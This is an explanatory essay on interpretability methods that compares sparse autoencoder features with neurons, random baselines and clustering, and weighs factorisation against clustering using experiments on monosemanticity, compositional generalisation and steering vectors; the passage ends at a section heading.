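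This control applies the same method to a random network instead of a trained one. It shows that a high score does not prove that a feature reflects learned computation. It does not compare SAE features with neurons or PCA directions, and SAE features could be the most monosemantic units in both networks.

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why a random network would produce features that people can label. Text may already have the required structure, because most words and topics are rare, and random layers may largely preserve it. Alternatively, random layers may amplify this structure or even create it. They used small artificial examples to show that both are plausible, but did not determine which explains their results. Under either hypothesis, the SAE may be describing the random network correctly, and the mistake would be in what people conclude from the score.

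Other experiments had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer transformer and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the SAE's features responded to a single token. Others, which the researchers could not convincingly explain, responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as computer code. The gap that Heap and colleagues found narrowed as the models grew, so a comparison with a random network may show a clear difference in a small model but not in a large one.

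They also discuss a study by Karvonen and colleagues (2024), in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing transformers than in random ones. They reply that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. A concept such as "serendipitous" appears rarely in text, so a method that looks for rare patterns can find it even in a random transformer. If they are right, chess is a better test of whether SAEs find learned concepts, but chess results are weaker evidence about scores on language models.

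### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random instead. This bears more directly on whether SAEs choose better directions than chance. Their main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with 73,728 features, and 500 million tokens of text. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

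- In the frozen-decoder version, the directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when to activate each feature.
- In the frozen-encoder version, random weights determine what each feature responds to. The SAE learns only the threshold and the direction it adds to the reconstruction.
- In the soft-frozen version, the directions start out random and can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

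The restricted versions performed almost as well as the ordinary SAEs on all four standard measures:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts, such as sentiment, from features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

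Each interpretability score comes from a single run, so the gap of 0.03 could be larger or smaller in a repeat, but most of the score did not require freely learned directions. The last row matters because defenders of SAEs often point to causal effects. If changing partly random features alters the model's behaviour just as precisely, a successful intervention does not prove that an SAE has found the directions the network uses.

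These baselines are only partly random, however. The frozen-decoder version still learns when each feature is active, and interpretability scores depend on that. In the soft-frozen version, training can also change the directions considerably. A direction of length 1 that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6 perpendicular to that starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). This is substantial, because two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. In the earlier test by Paulo and colleagues, an SAE with entirely random weights scored only about 0.55, close to guessing. A high score therefore requires some learning, but the SAE need not learn the right directions.

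The frozen-encoder version is the closest to the random directions that Cunningham and colleagues tested, which scored far below SAE features. One possible explanation is how often the units are active. Cunningham and colleagues only set negative values to zero, so a random direction could be active on about half of all inputs. In one of the settings Korznikov and colleagues used, the SAE has 73,728 features with 160 active at a time, so the average feature is active on about one token in 460. Such a feature responds only to the most extreme inputs along its direction, and those inputs may have something obvious in common even if the direction is random.

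Rarity remains a plausible explanation that neither study tested directly. The K-strongest control for PCA and ICA seems to count against it, since making those directions rarer barely helped them. But the control could not make them nearly as rare as one token in 460, because with 512 directions that would require K to be about 1. The two studies also used different models and scores, which limits comparison between them.

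The true features of a real network are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations and gave each the correct dictionary size and L0. When all directions were equally common, the TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of features on each input, recovered 99.9% of the directions. BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number across a batch of inputs, matched 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8, though it still explained about 67% of the variation in the activations.

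In a more realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three kinds of SAE recovered 7 to 9%, though all four explained about 71% of the variation. With the frequencies used in the experiment, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all occurrences, so an SAE can explain much of the variation while missing nearly every rare direction. If real activations behave similarly, common concepts may get clean features while rare ones remain mixed together. TopK succeeded in the simpler case, so the failure is not inherent in sparse dictionaries, but no SAE came close to full recovery when frequencies varied.

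Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard measures are not enough to show that a decomposition is meaningful. Given their results, the features could still be monosemantic in the loose sense that each responds to one recognisable concept. A score of 0.87 suggests that many of the partly random features are also monosemantic in this sense.

### The margin over each baseline

The evidence that SAE features are more monosemantic than neurons is fairly good. SAE features did better than neurons in a one-layer transformer on blinded ratings, automated scores and tests of the units' effects, and they did better on automated scores again in Claude 3 Sonnet. The later result on key-value memories casts doubt on the size of the margin, which may be small in some networks, especially on automated scores.

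There is less evidence comparing SAEs with PCA and ICA, and it comes mainly from the residual stream of one very small model. SAE features were clearly better in the early layers, but ICA matched them by layer 4 with less training data, so these results don't show that SAEs beat ICA in general. Among the newer methods, transcoders seem to do better than SAEs.

Random directions are the most difficult comparison. SAE features easily beat them in 2023, but almost all of that advantage disappeared in 2026, when the comparison was with an SAE that had some weights frozen at random values but still learned its other weights and thresholds. SAE features may therefore be easy to label largely because they are active on few inputs, and less because of their directions.

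Sharkey's first claim was reasonable given the evidence he had, but it is safest when "other methods" means neurons. He had no direct evidence that it held for clustering, because neither of the 2023 studies compared sparse autoencoder features with clusters.

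## Are clusters of activations monosemantic too?

If clusters of activations are monosemantic as well, Sharkey's first claim is no reason to prefer SAEs to clustering.

### Why a small region should have one meaning

Black and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect monosemantic clusters. Neural networks compute approximately smooth functions, so later layers transform two nearby activations in nearly the same way. Inputs that are transformed in the same way probably have something in common, so a small enough region of activation space should contain inputs of one kind. Nearest-neighbour search, which finds similar items by looking for nearby vectors, works for the same reason.

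Smoothness predicts that small clusters will be monosemantic, but not that SAE features will be. A feature can be active anywhere beyond a threshold along its direction, which is a vast region. Two activations in which a feature is equally strong may differ in every other respect, and later neurons may respond to them quite differently.

The argument that a small enough cluster is monosemantic doesn't specify how small it must be. A cluster with one member is trivially monosemantic, but one containing half the dataset almost certainly isn't. Only experiments can establish whether real clusters are small enough. The choice of algorithm also matters, because density-based clustering can leave outliers unassigned, while k-means assigns every point to a cluster.

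### Clusters in an image classifier and a language model

Black and colleagues used HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm, to cluster activations from InceptionV1 and from GPT-2 small, a language model. Each activation vector held the values of all channels at one position in an image for InceptionV1, or the inputs to a layer's MLP neurons at one token of text for GPT-2. The researchers found that most clusters in both networks were monosemantic. Some InceptionV1 clusters corresponded to a specific type of animal, and some GPT-2 clusters corresponded to DNA strings or a particular emotional state.

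They also clustered spline codes. A spline code has one entry for every neuron from a chosen layer to a later one, which is 1 if the neuron's total input is above its threshold and 0 otherwise. If four neurons receive total inputs of 1.2, −0.4, 3.0 and −2.1, the code is 1010. All activations in the same polytope share a code. The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of entries in which they differ. The codes 1010 and 1011 differ in one neuron, so the network applies almost the same linear map to both activations, unless that neuron has unusually large weights.

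Clustering the codes also grouped inputs with similar meanings. One cluster from an early layer of GPT-2 contained "http" and "https", and one from a later layer contained different terms for groups of patients in medical trials. The researchers found this mildly surprising, because the codes seem to discard all information about magnitude. But each entry shows which side of a boundary the activation is on, and thousands of these constraints leave only a small region where it can lie.

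The evidence for monosemanticity is informal. Black and colleagues looked at examples from each cluster and decided what the examples had in common, without blinded ratings or any measure of recall. They chose the InceptionV1 examples at random from clusters with enough images, which reduces the risk of cherry-picking. But some labels were guesses, such as "words followed by commas (or conjunctive pronouns?)" for one GPT-2 cluster. HDBSCAN can set aside outliers, which may also have helped, since densely packed activations are probably the easiest to label.

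One measurement in "Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" includes an untrained network as a control. For pairs of images, the paper divides the Hamming distance between their spline codes by the ordinary distance between their activations, which gives the density of polytope boundaries between the two. In the trained InceptionV1, boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, grew in later layers, and was absent in the untrained network. Spline codes therefore carry some information about learned categories, although this doesn't establish that any particular cluster is monosemantic.

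Black and colleagues then used NMF to find 64 directions in layer 4 of GPT-2 and checked which clusters contained the activations closest to each direction. These directions also looked largely monosemantic, as did NMF directions in InceptionV1. This is some evidence against Sharkey's later view that NMF directions are polysemantic, but the plots covered only the activations most similar to each direction, where polysemanticity is hardest to detect. The experiment also doesn't show whether clusters or directions are more monosemantic, because both passed the same informal inspection.

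### K-means directions and an early sparse autoencoder

Clustering was already an established way to find concepts in image models. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) cites ACE, which Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019, as a method that discovers concepts automatically by clustering. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) scores k-means and an SAE on the same measure.

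They used a ResNet50 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. For each image, they averaged the activation of each of the 256 neurons in an early layer over all positions in the image. They ran k-means on the resulting vectors, using cosine similarity, and treated each centroid as a direction u. The strength of this direction on an image x is f(x)·u, where f(x) is the image's vector of averaged activations. Strengths for neurons and PCA directions are computed the same way, so the same score can be applied to all three.

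That score, the interpretability index, measures how similar the five images with the highest strengths are to one another:

II(u) = (1/M) Σⱼ Σₖ sim(xⱼ, xₖ), with M = 5

The sum runs over all pairs of the five images. Dividing by M rather than by the number of pairs affects only the scale, which is arbitrary. For most comparisons, the similarity came from LPIPS, which passes both images through a pretrained image classifier and compares the resulting feature maps. LPIPS measures difference, so the scores are negative, and a score closer to zero means a more interpretable direction.

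Klindt and colleagues checked LPIPS against the human experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which people predicted which of two images would activate a neuron strongly. The LPIPS prediction was the image more similar to the neuron's top examples. In the early layers of a ResNet50, agreement between LPIPS and people reached 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower in later layers, so Klindt and colleagues restricted their main analysis to an early layer, where the index is still only a rough substitute for human judgement.

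K-means directions had an average score of −0.0159, higher than neurons, PCA, ICA and NMF. Using 128, 256 or 512 centroids made no difference. An appendix compares k-means with an SAE that had an L1 penalty, the sum-of-strengths penalty described earlier, at several dictionary sizes and penalty weights. The SAE also beat the neurons, but its best average was −0.0188, below that of k-means.

This shows that an SAE doesn't automatically find more interpretable directions than k-means, but the SAE was small, early and short of data. It followed a 2022 design by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge and trained for 200 passes on 50,000 activations, one for each training image. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations, 160,000 times as many. A concept that occurs in one image in 10,000 would have only five examples, which is very few to learn a feature from, whereas k-means with 256 groups has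 about 195 images per centroid on average. Averaging over positions also mixes everything in the image into one vector, while SAEs for language models usually receive each token's activation separately. A modern SAE with more data could well do better.

The index may also favour k-means because it is higher when images are similar in every way. Suppose an SAE feature responds to red things, and its top five images show a car, a door, a bird, a flower and a shirt. The images look very different, although the feature stands for one concept. If a centroid's top five images all show red cars, they will be much more similar, but "red car" is no more of a single concept than "red". The index measures how narrow a direction is as well as how monosemantic it is, and centroids tend to be narrow because they are averages of whole activations.

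Scoring centroids as directions also means that the top images may not belong to the cluster. Suppose the centroid direction is (0.6, 0.8) and two activations are (3, 4) and (10, 0). The first points along the centroid and has a strength of 5. The second points in a different direction and might belong to another cluster, but it ranks higher because its strength is 6. The main result is therefore about k-means as a way of choosing directions, and only indirectly about the groups it forms.

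Two appendix analyses instead score centroids by distance, which is closer to cluster membership. In one, Klindt and colleagues moved step by step from one centroid to another and calculated the index from the images nearest to each point. Scores were high at the centroids and dropped sharply in between. We would expect this pattern if clusters were coherent and the space between them held a mixture, but the drop may also occur because few images lie near a point between two distant clusters.

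In an automated version of the human experiment, k-means directions were more predictable than neurons even when the test images produced weaker activations, from the middle of the range. The gain was largest for colour and smallest for object class. Applying k-means to recordings from macaque visual cortex gave similar results. In one dataset of 449 recording sites and 1,379 images, clusters were more interpretable than single sites and included groups for faces, round objects and keyboard keys.

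The cluster directions already had an advantage over neurons in an untrained network, so it can't be entirely due to learned concepts. The problem that Heap and colleagues found for SAEs therefore applies to clusters too. Training did change which properties the directions captured. Colour predicted their responses best before training, but object class became a better predictor afterwards.

### Clusters of words in BERT

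People have rated clusters of activations from language models. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered the activations of BERT, a 12-layer language model, on about 210,000 words from news articles. They used hierarchical clustering, which starts with each activation in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the variance within groups, and stopped at 1,000 clusters. Three annotators examined 279 random clusters from the last layer, reading each word in its sentence.

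The annotators found 243 of the 279 clusters (87%) meaningful. Fleiss' kappa for their agreement was 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some distinctions were surprisingly fine. BERT's activations for decimal numbers formed separate clusters for percentages and amounts of money, and those for people's names formed separate clusters for baseball and soccer players.

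"Meaningful" is a more lenient standard than "monosemantic", because annotators could accept any relation between words, including a shared suffix or capital letter. Many clusters received several labels. Dalvi and colleagues give the example of a cluster of German football players' first names, all at the start of a sentence, which would get four labels covering nationality, sport, type of name and position in the sentence. All four labels apply to every word in the cluster, so it isn't polysemantic. Each label has high precision, but the full description is long.

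The clusters do less well on recall, because many cover only part of a broader concept. Annotators judged that 142 of 187 clusters (76%) would still form a meaningful group if merged with their nearest relative. For example, one cluster might contain American rock bands and its nearest relative British ones. A high share of meaningful clusters therefore partly reflects how finely the algorithm divided the data.

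The result also depends on which concepts count. When Dalvi and colleagues required at least 90% of a cluster's words to share a standard part-of-speech tag, only 30% of the 1,000 clusters qualified. With nine broader tags, 50% did. Their selection of words may also have raised the 87% figure, because they excluded function words and any word that occurred more than ten times. They excluded these words partly because hierarchical clustering compares all pairs of activations, which takes about 400 GB of memory for 200,000 activations.

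Later papers build on the same procedure. *ConceptX* (2022) combines clustering with human annotation and automatic matching to linguistic categories. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022) applies the procedure to models after training on a specific task. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) uses the clusters to explain individual predictions, and its different clusters capture different senses of a word such as "trump".

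### Language-model comparisons since 2025

In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared hierarchical clustering with an SAE that predicts a later layer's activations from an earlier one's. They ran four language models on movie reviews, toxic comments and news. For each text, they found the word that contributed most to the model's prediction and that word's cluster or SAE feature. Four other language models then rated how well typical words or sentences from that cluster or feature explained the prediction.

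The average rating was 1.80 for the SAE and 1.68 for clustering. The gap is only about a seventh of the standard deviation, and both methods won 44% of their comparisons with other methods. The judges agreed only moderately with one another, and they rated explanations of predictions rather than monosemanticity. For example, a cluster of actors' names has one clear meaning but doesn't explain why a model classified a review as negative.

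The researchers' human study did not include the SAE. Fourteen people looked at word clouds for 19 movie reviews and guessed whether the model had classified each review as positive or negative. Their guesses matched the model's prediction 54% of the time with hierarchical clusters (kappa 0.59), little better than the 50% expected by chance, and 78% of the time with the researchers' own method (kappa 0.86). That method uses vector quantisation, in which a neural network learns a list of vectors and assigns each activation to one of them. This is also a kind of clustering, so the poor result for hierarchical clusters doesn't apply to every method that puts each activation in one group.

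Yu and colleagues also compared clustering methods by having three language models rank the concepts from vector quantisation, hierarchical clustering and k-means by how well they fitted a model's predictions. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, vector quantisation had the best average rank in eight, hierarchical clustering in three and k-means in one. The researchers developed the vector quantisation method themselves, but if the ranking is right, tests that use only k-means may underestimate clustering. Hierarchical clustering is hard to scale: it needed 229 GB of memory for 200,000 tokens and failed on larger datasets, while k-means processed 500,000 tokens in about seven minutes.

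They also compared their clusters with an SAE, measuring how often each unit was active and how much removing it changed the model's confidence. They did not compare how easily people could label the units. For this test, they assigned each token to its most active SAE feature. Garg and colleagues likewise used one feature per word in their ratings. Using one feature per token or word makes the methods easier to compare, but it turns the SAE into a kind of clustering by ignoring the other features active on the same token.

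Black and colleagues describe clustering as a sparse dictionary in which only one feature can be active at a time. This suggests testing whether features become less interpretable as more are active together. In *Beyond Top Words*, Joh and Yu (2026) trained SAEs on vectors that represent whole documents and varied the number of active features per document. They scored each feature's label by detection on 60 documents. In all three document collections, the share of active features with reliable labels fell as more features could be active. With a dictionary of 2,048 features trained on newsgroup posts, 721 labels had an F1 of at least 0.8 when eight features could be active, compared with 282 when 32 could. The trend suggests that allowing features to combine may make them less monosemantic, but extending it to clustering is speculative because Joh and Yu tested no labels with fewer than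 four active features.

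## What does factorisation offer that clustering does not?

Clusters of activations can also be monosemantic, so Sharkey's case for preferring SAEs to clustering depends mainly on his second reason, that SAEs split activations into parts that combine. How useful this is depends on how many combinations the data contain and whether the network's activations behave like sums of such parts.

### One formula for both methods

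Clustering and factorisation both approximate a table of activations by the product of two other tables:

X ≈ ZD

Each row of X is one activation. D is the dictionary, with one centroid or component per row. Each row of Z is a code that states how much of every dictionary entry goes into one activation. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, use this formula, with different letters, for the main methods of finding concepts in image classifiers. All of them try to make the squared error small, but they restrict Z and D differently:

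| Method | Code Z | Dictionary D |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | a single 1 in each row, zeros elsewhere | any vectors |
| PCA | any numbers | perpendicular directions of length 1 |
| NMF | zero or positive numbers | zero or positive numbers |
| Sparse coding and SAEs | few non-zero numbers in each row | any vectors, usually of length 1 |

In the earlier k-means example, with centroids at (1.5, 1) and (8.5, 9), the activation (8, 9) has the code (0, 1). If the code could contain any numbers, (−0.9, 1.1) would reproduce the activation exactly. But "minus 0.9 of the first group" is hard to interpret, so a less constrained code can reduce the error while being harder to understand.

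Even an SAE with only one active feature differs slightly from k-means. The feature is a direction that can be scaled by any positive strength, while the entry for a cluster is always 1, so k-means represents every input in the cluster by the same point, the centroid.

Fel and colleagues write that k-means "cannot capture compositions of concepts", because it assigns each activation only one concept. They compared k-means, PCA and NMF on the second-to-last layer of three image classifiers, using ten classes of photographs. In a ResNet50, the relative error was 0.66 for k-means, 0.57 for NMF and 0.54 for PCA. But k-means concepts were the most stable when they ran each method on different subsets of the data, with a score of 0.08 compared with 0.14 for NMF and 0.38 for PCA (lower is better). Its reconstructions were also at least as close to real activations as those of the other methods.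 A centroid is an average of similar activations, whereas a sum of components can land where no real activation lies. The comparison did not include an SAE.

### Colours, shapes and sizes

Suppose a dataset contains objects in 10 colours, 10 shapes and 10 sizes, and all 1,000 combinations are equally common. Suppose also that the activation for an object is the sum of a colour vector, a shape vector and a size vector. To represent every kind of object exactly, clustering needs 1,000 centroids, each with a three-word label such as "small red cube", for a total of 3,000 words. Factorisation needs 30 components, each with a one-word label, for a total of 30 words. A fourth property with ten values would raise the number of centroids to 10,000 and the number of components to 40.

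Factorisation makes the dictionary smaller, but it doesn't reduce the number of bits needed to name a single object. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, the dictionary needs 30 entries instead of 1,000 centroids. Picking one centroid out of 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 10. Picking one colour, one shape and one size takes 3 × log₂ 10 bits, which is the same number because 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000.

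This calculation assumes that whoever reads the code knows the three groups. A standard SAE has no such groups, so its code has to specify which 3 of the 30 components are active. Picking one of the 4,060 possible combinations takes about 12 bits. Naming an object then takes slightly more bits with factorisation than with clustering, even without counting the bits needed to record how strong each component is.

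Factorisation, unlike clustering, lets a single entry, such as "red", help to explain activations that otherwise have little in common. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, credit SAEs with some ability to explain many observations together because one dictionary serves for every activation in a layer, but k-means also uses one list of centroids for a whole layer.

### Combinations that did not occur in the data

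Factorisation and clustering differ most on a combination of features that was missing from the data. Suppose the activations are (2, 5) for a red square, (2, 1) for a red circle and (7, 5) for a blue square, and that no blue circle has occurred. Changing red to blue adds (5, 0), so if activations are sums, a blue circle should be at (2, 1) + (5, 0) = (7, 1). A factorisation with separate parts for colour and shape can represent this point exactly and label it correctly. K-means with a centroid at each of the three known points wrongly assigns it to the nearest one, the blue square, and the only sign of a problem is the large distance of 4. A density-based method might instead treat the blue circle as an outlier.

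If each activation is a sum of vectors for its attribute values, such as a colour and a shape, factorisation can learn every combination from a few examples. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) proves that seeing each value in two combinations is enough. With 10 colours and 10 shapes, that is 20 of the 100 combinations, whereas clustering needs examples of all 100.

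Networks don't always learn activations of this kind. When the researchers trained image classifiers from scratch, a greater variety of combinations helped the classifiers recognise new ones, but more images of the same combinations did not. The activations became sums of separate parts only when the variety was high. The pretrained models DINO and CLIP did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect, which suggests their activations are only partly additive.

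Clustering can be more compact if few combinations occur. With 20 kinds of object, it needs 20 centroids, while factorisation may still need all 30 components. Identifying an object then takes about 4.3 bits (log₂ 20) with clustering, instead of 10 with factorisation. But 20 three-word labels contain 60 words, compared with 30 for the components. Clustering gives a shorter description in words only if the combinations have short names, such as "stop sign" for "red octagonal sign".

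Uselis and colleagues found that most adjective-noun pairs never occur in LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images. Factorisation can have an advantage over clustering even with these gaps. With 1,000 adjectives and 1,000 nouns, clustering would need 10,000 centroids to cover just 1% of the possible pairs, while factorisation would need 2,000 components. The missing pairs also include plausible ones, such as "melted apple", which a model may encounter later.

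### Composition and superposition

Factorisation is useful when concepts combine, but superposition works best when they rarely do. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) distinguishes composition from superposition, which people often treat as one idea. He uses examples from Thorpe (1989) in which binary neurons represent coloured shapes.

In a local code, each coloured shape has its own neuron, much as it would have its own cluster. In a compositional code, each colour and each shape has its own neuron, so a green square activates two neurons. In a dense code, each coloured shape has an arbitrary pattern across all the neurons, and four neurons are enough for 16 coloured shapes. The dense code uses superposition but not composition, because the patterns for a green square and a green circle need not have anything in common.

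Composition and superposition both use up the limited number of patterns a set of neurons can have, so more of one leaves less room for the other. Four on-off neurons have 16 patterns. If features can combine freely, every subset of them needs its own pattern, so only four features fit, because four features have 16 subsets. If at most two can be active at a time, five features fit, because they have one empty subset, five single ones and ten pairs. If exactly one is active at a time, 16 features fit. With 20 neurons, the limits are 20 features if they combine freely, 1,447 if at most two are active, and more than a million if exactly one is. These figures only show how many features fit. Olah notes that recovering them from superposition requires a non-linear step.

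SAEs are suited to data in which a few features out of many are active together. If only one concept were ever present at a time, clustering would lose little. If every concept combined freely with every other, a network would have no room for superposition, and a dictionary with more features than dimensions would serve no purpose.

A local code also has advantages over a compositional code. With a local code, a later neuron can respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles and white circles, by adding up the right inputs. It can't do this with a compositional code, because the inputs from a black circle and a white triangle add up to black + circle + white + triangle, and so do the inputs from a black triangle and a white circle. The inputs from the first two objects therefore can't both be above the neuron's threshold while those from the last two are both below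 it.

A local code can represent a red circle next to a blue square by activating two neurons, one for "red circle" and one for "blue square". A compositional code activates "red", "circle", "blue" and "square", as it would for a blue circle next to a red square, so it loses which colour belongs to which shape. *Relational Composition* (2024) warns that a search for meaningful vectors can miss this relational information. A network might track it with "ID" vectors, which refer to an object without describing it and would look meaningless to someone labelling features.

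Clustering could distinguish the two pictures, but it would need a separate cluster for every pair of objects. With 1,000 kinds of object, there are 499,500 pairs of different kinds.

### Understanding each part separately

A dictionary of 10,000 features has almost 50 million pairs, so nobody could learn what each pair means. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, therefore argue that interpretability requires independent additivity, the property mentioned earlier, which they write as follows:

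e(z) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

Here z is the full code for an activation, z₁ is the same code with every feature except the first set to zero, and e(z) is the explanation of z. The meaning of the plus sign depends on the type of explanation. Vectors add in the ordinary way, while adding words usually means putting them next to each other, so "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" become "the big blue bouncy ball".

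If the explanation is a vector, any linear decoder satisfies the definition. Suppose one feature has direction (1, 0) and strength 3, and another has direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5. Their contributions are (3, 0) and (3, 4), which add up to (6, 4). Neither contribution changes when the other feature is switched on or off. The decoder also adds a fixed learned offset once, regardless of which features are active. K-means satisfies the definition trivially, since no two clusters are ever active together.

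An activation can be the exact sum of several feature directions even if its meaning isn't the sum of their meanings. Suppose the activation for "fake gun" is exactly the sum of a "fake" direction and a "gun" direction, and the gun feature is labelled "a weapon that fires bullets". The reconstruction is perfect, but the explanation is false, because most fake guns don't fire bullets. The word "fake" changes what "gun" implies. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2024) gives the similar example of "hot" and "dog", which do not combine to mean "hot dog".

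Ordinary adjectives can cause a milder form of the same problem. A small elephant is much bigger than a large mouse, so "small" means little without its noun. "Red" depends much less on what it describes. Independent additivity may therefore hold for some features in a dictionary and fail for others, and we cannot tell which from a low reconstruction error.

### Changing one part at a time

Separate components let a researcher change one property of an activation without changing the others. To turn the activation for a red car into one for a blue car, the researcher subtracts the "red" direction and adds the "blue" direction. If "red" is a reusable part, the same edit should work for a red door and, in the example with 1,000 objects, for all 100 combinations of shape and size. A failure in any of these cases would be evidence against the label "red".

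Clusters don't support this kind of prediction. Replacing an activation with the centroid for blue cars also erases everything that made this car different from other cars. With 1,000 centroids, there are 999,000 possible moves from one to another, and the clustering doesn't relate these moves to each other. A researcher could subtract the red-car centroid from the blue-car centroid and apply the difference to a door, but this already treats activations as sums.

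Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that independent additivity lets researchers understand an intervention on one feature without knowing which others are active. But the linear decoder ensures this only for the reconstructed activation. Later neurons have thresholds, so two features together can switch on a neuron that neither would switch on alone, as in the earlier example of the "car" neuron. Testing features one at a time would miss this effect.

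### Experiments on adding concept directions

Some experiments test additivity directly. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave an image model, ViT-B/16, a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. They added the activations for the two separate pictures and compared the sum with the activation for the combined picture. Over ten such examples, the similarity was significantly higher than the baseline, which was the similarity between the two separate activations (p < 0.00001). Adding the pictures' pixels gave no significant improvement (p ≈ 0.88), so the effect comes from the network, not the images. But ten examples is a small sample, and beating the baseline is a much weaker result than showing that the sum equals the combined activation.

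Stein and colleagues tested more combinations and compared several ways of finding the directions. Their data were pictures of single objects in three colours and three shapes, photographs of birds in three colours and three sizes, and true and false statements on three topics. They took activations from CLIP for the images and from Llama 2 13B for the statements. As a reference, they averaged the activations of all examples with a known property, such as all red objects.

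They then scored each example by its cosine similarity to each concept vector and trained a linear model to detect a combination, such as "red sphere", from the scores for "red" and "sphere". A result of 1 means the model ranked every example of a combination above every example without it.

| Source of the concept vectors | Coloured shapes | Birds | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of labelled examples | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
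| PCA | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| K-means | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Random vectors | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

The first row suggests that simple colours and shapes combine almost perfectly in CLIP (the paper's text gives 0.97 instead of 1.00), while the properties of statements combine much less well in Llama. Dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, was only slightly better than k-means on the coloured shapes and no better on the other two.

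This result is consistent with the argument for factorisation, because the test gave every example a score for several k-means centroids at once. It kept the k-means dictionary D but dropped the restriction on Z. The result suggests that clustering fails to combine concepts because it allows only one nonzero entry in each example's code, and that the centroids may be nearly as good as learned components.

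NMF directions also separated examples of a concept from other examples fairly well, with an average score of 0.91 on the coloured shapes, where 0.5 is chance, but they scored only 0.78 in the test of combinations. A direction can therefore identify a concept well without combining well with others.

Stein and colleagues found that, in the averages, the directions for colours were roughly perpendicular to those for shapes, but not to one another. This makes sense because an object has one colour and one shape, and adding a perpendicular vector doesn't change how far an activation lies along the original direction. They designed a method that looks for concepts in one subspace at a time and keeps the subspaces perpendicular. It scored 1.00 on the coloured shapes, but 0.65 on the birds and 0.55 on the statements, the same as k-means.

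Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) give a theoretical reason for the pattern in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They assume that a linear classifier reads the concepts from the activations, and that it must give the same answers whichever permitted set of combinations it was trained on. The classifier can then recognise all unseen combinations only if each activation is a sum of one vector per concept, and changes in one concept are perpendicular to changes in another. CLIP, SigLIP and DINO partly fit this description, and a closer fit tended to go with better results on unseen combinations.

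Experiments on language models have tested whether the effects of directions add up. A steering vector is the average activation for responses with some trait minus the average for responses without it. Adding it while a model writes pushes the text towards the trait. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, extracted vectors for 36 preferences, such as a formal tone or the use of similes, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. When they applied two vectors together, the traits scored 16 to 40 points lower on a 0–100 scale than when they applied each vector alone.

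Several of their methods average the vectors, which weakens each one and explains some of this loss. But the two methods that didn't average still lost 16 to 29 points. Their text also scored only 37 to 56 for coherence, although Subbiah and colleagues regarded 75 as the minimum. In a different writing test with four vectors, most methods no longer produced the requested traits at all.

Overlap between the vectors may explain part of the failure. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of −0.45 between the vectors for "concise" and "expert", and of 0.46 between those for "casual" and "empathetic". If all four vectors have length 1, adding "concise" and "expert" together leaves each trait at 55% of its intended strength, while adding "casual" and "empathetic" together raises each to 146%.

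Steering vectors come from comparisons of labelled responses, so SAE features might behave differently. Steering failures also depend on how researchers apply the vectors. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found that adding vectors for attributes such as language and conciseness works reliably if each is applied at the right layer and strength, and that vectors combine better the closer they are to perpendicular.

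## How many bits does each kind of description take?

Sharkey's argument is about the length of descriptions, and we can measure the length of a mathematical description exactly, in bits. Under the minimum description length principle, we should choose, among the models that fit the data well enough, the one that allows the shortest message from which another person could rebuild the data. In 2024, Ayonrinde and colleagues applied this principle to SAEs. They counted the bits needed for the unlabelled features and their strengths, but not for the words needed to explain them.

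### Activations as a message

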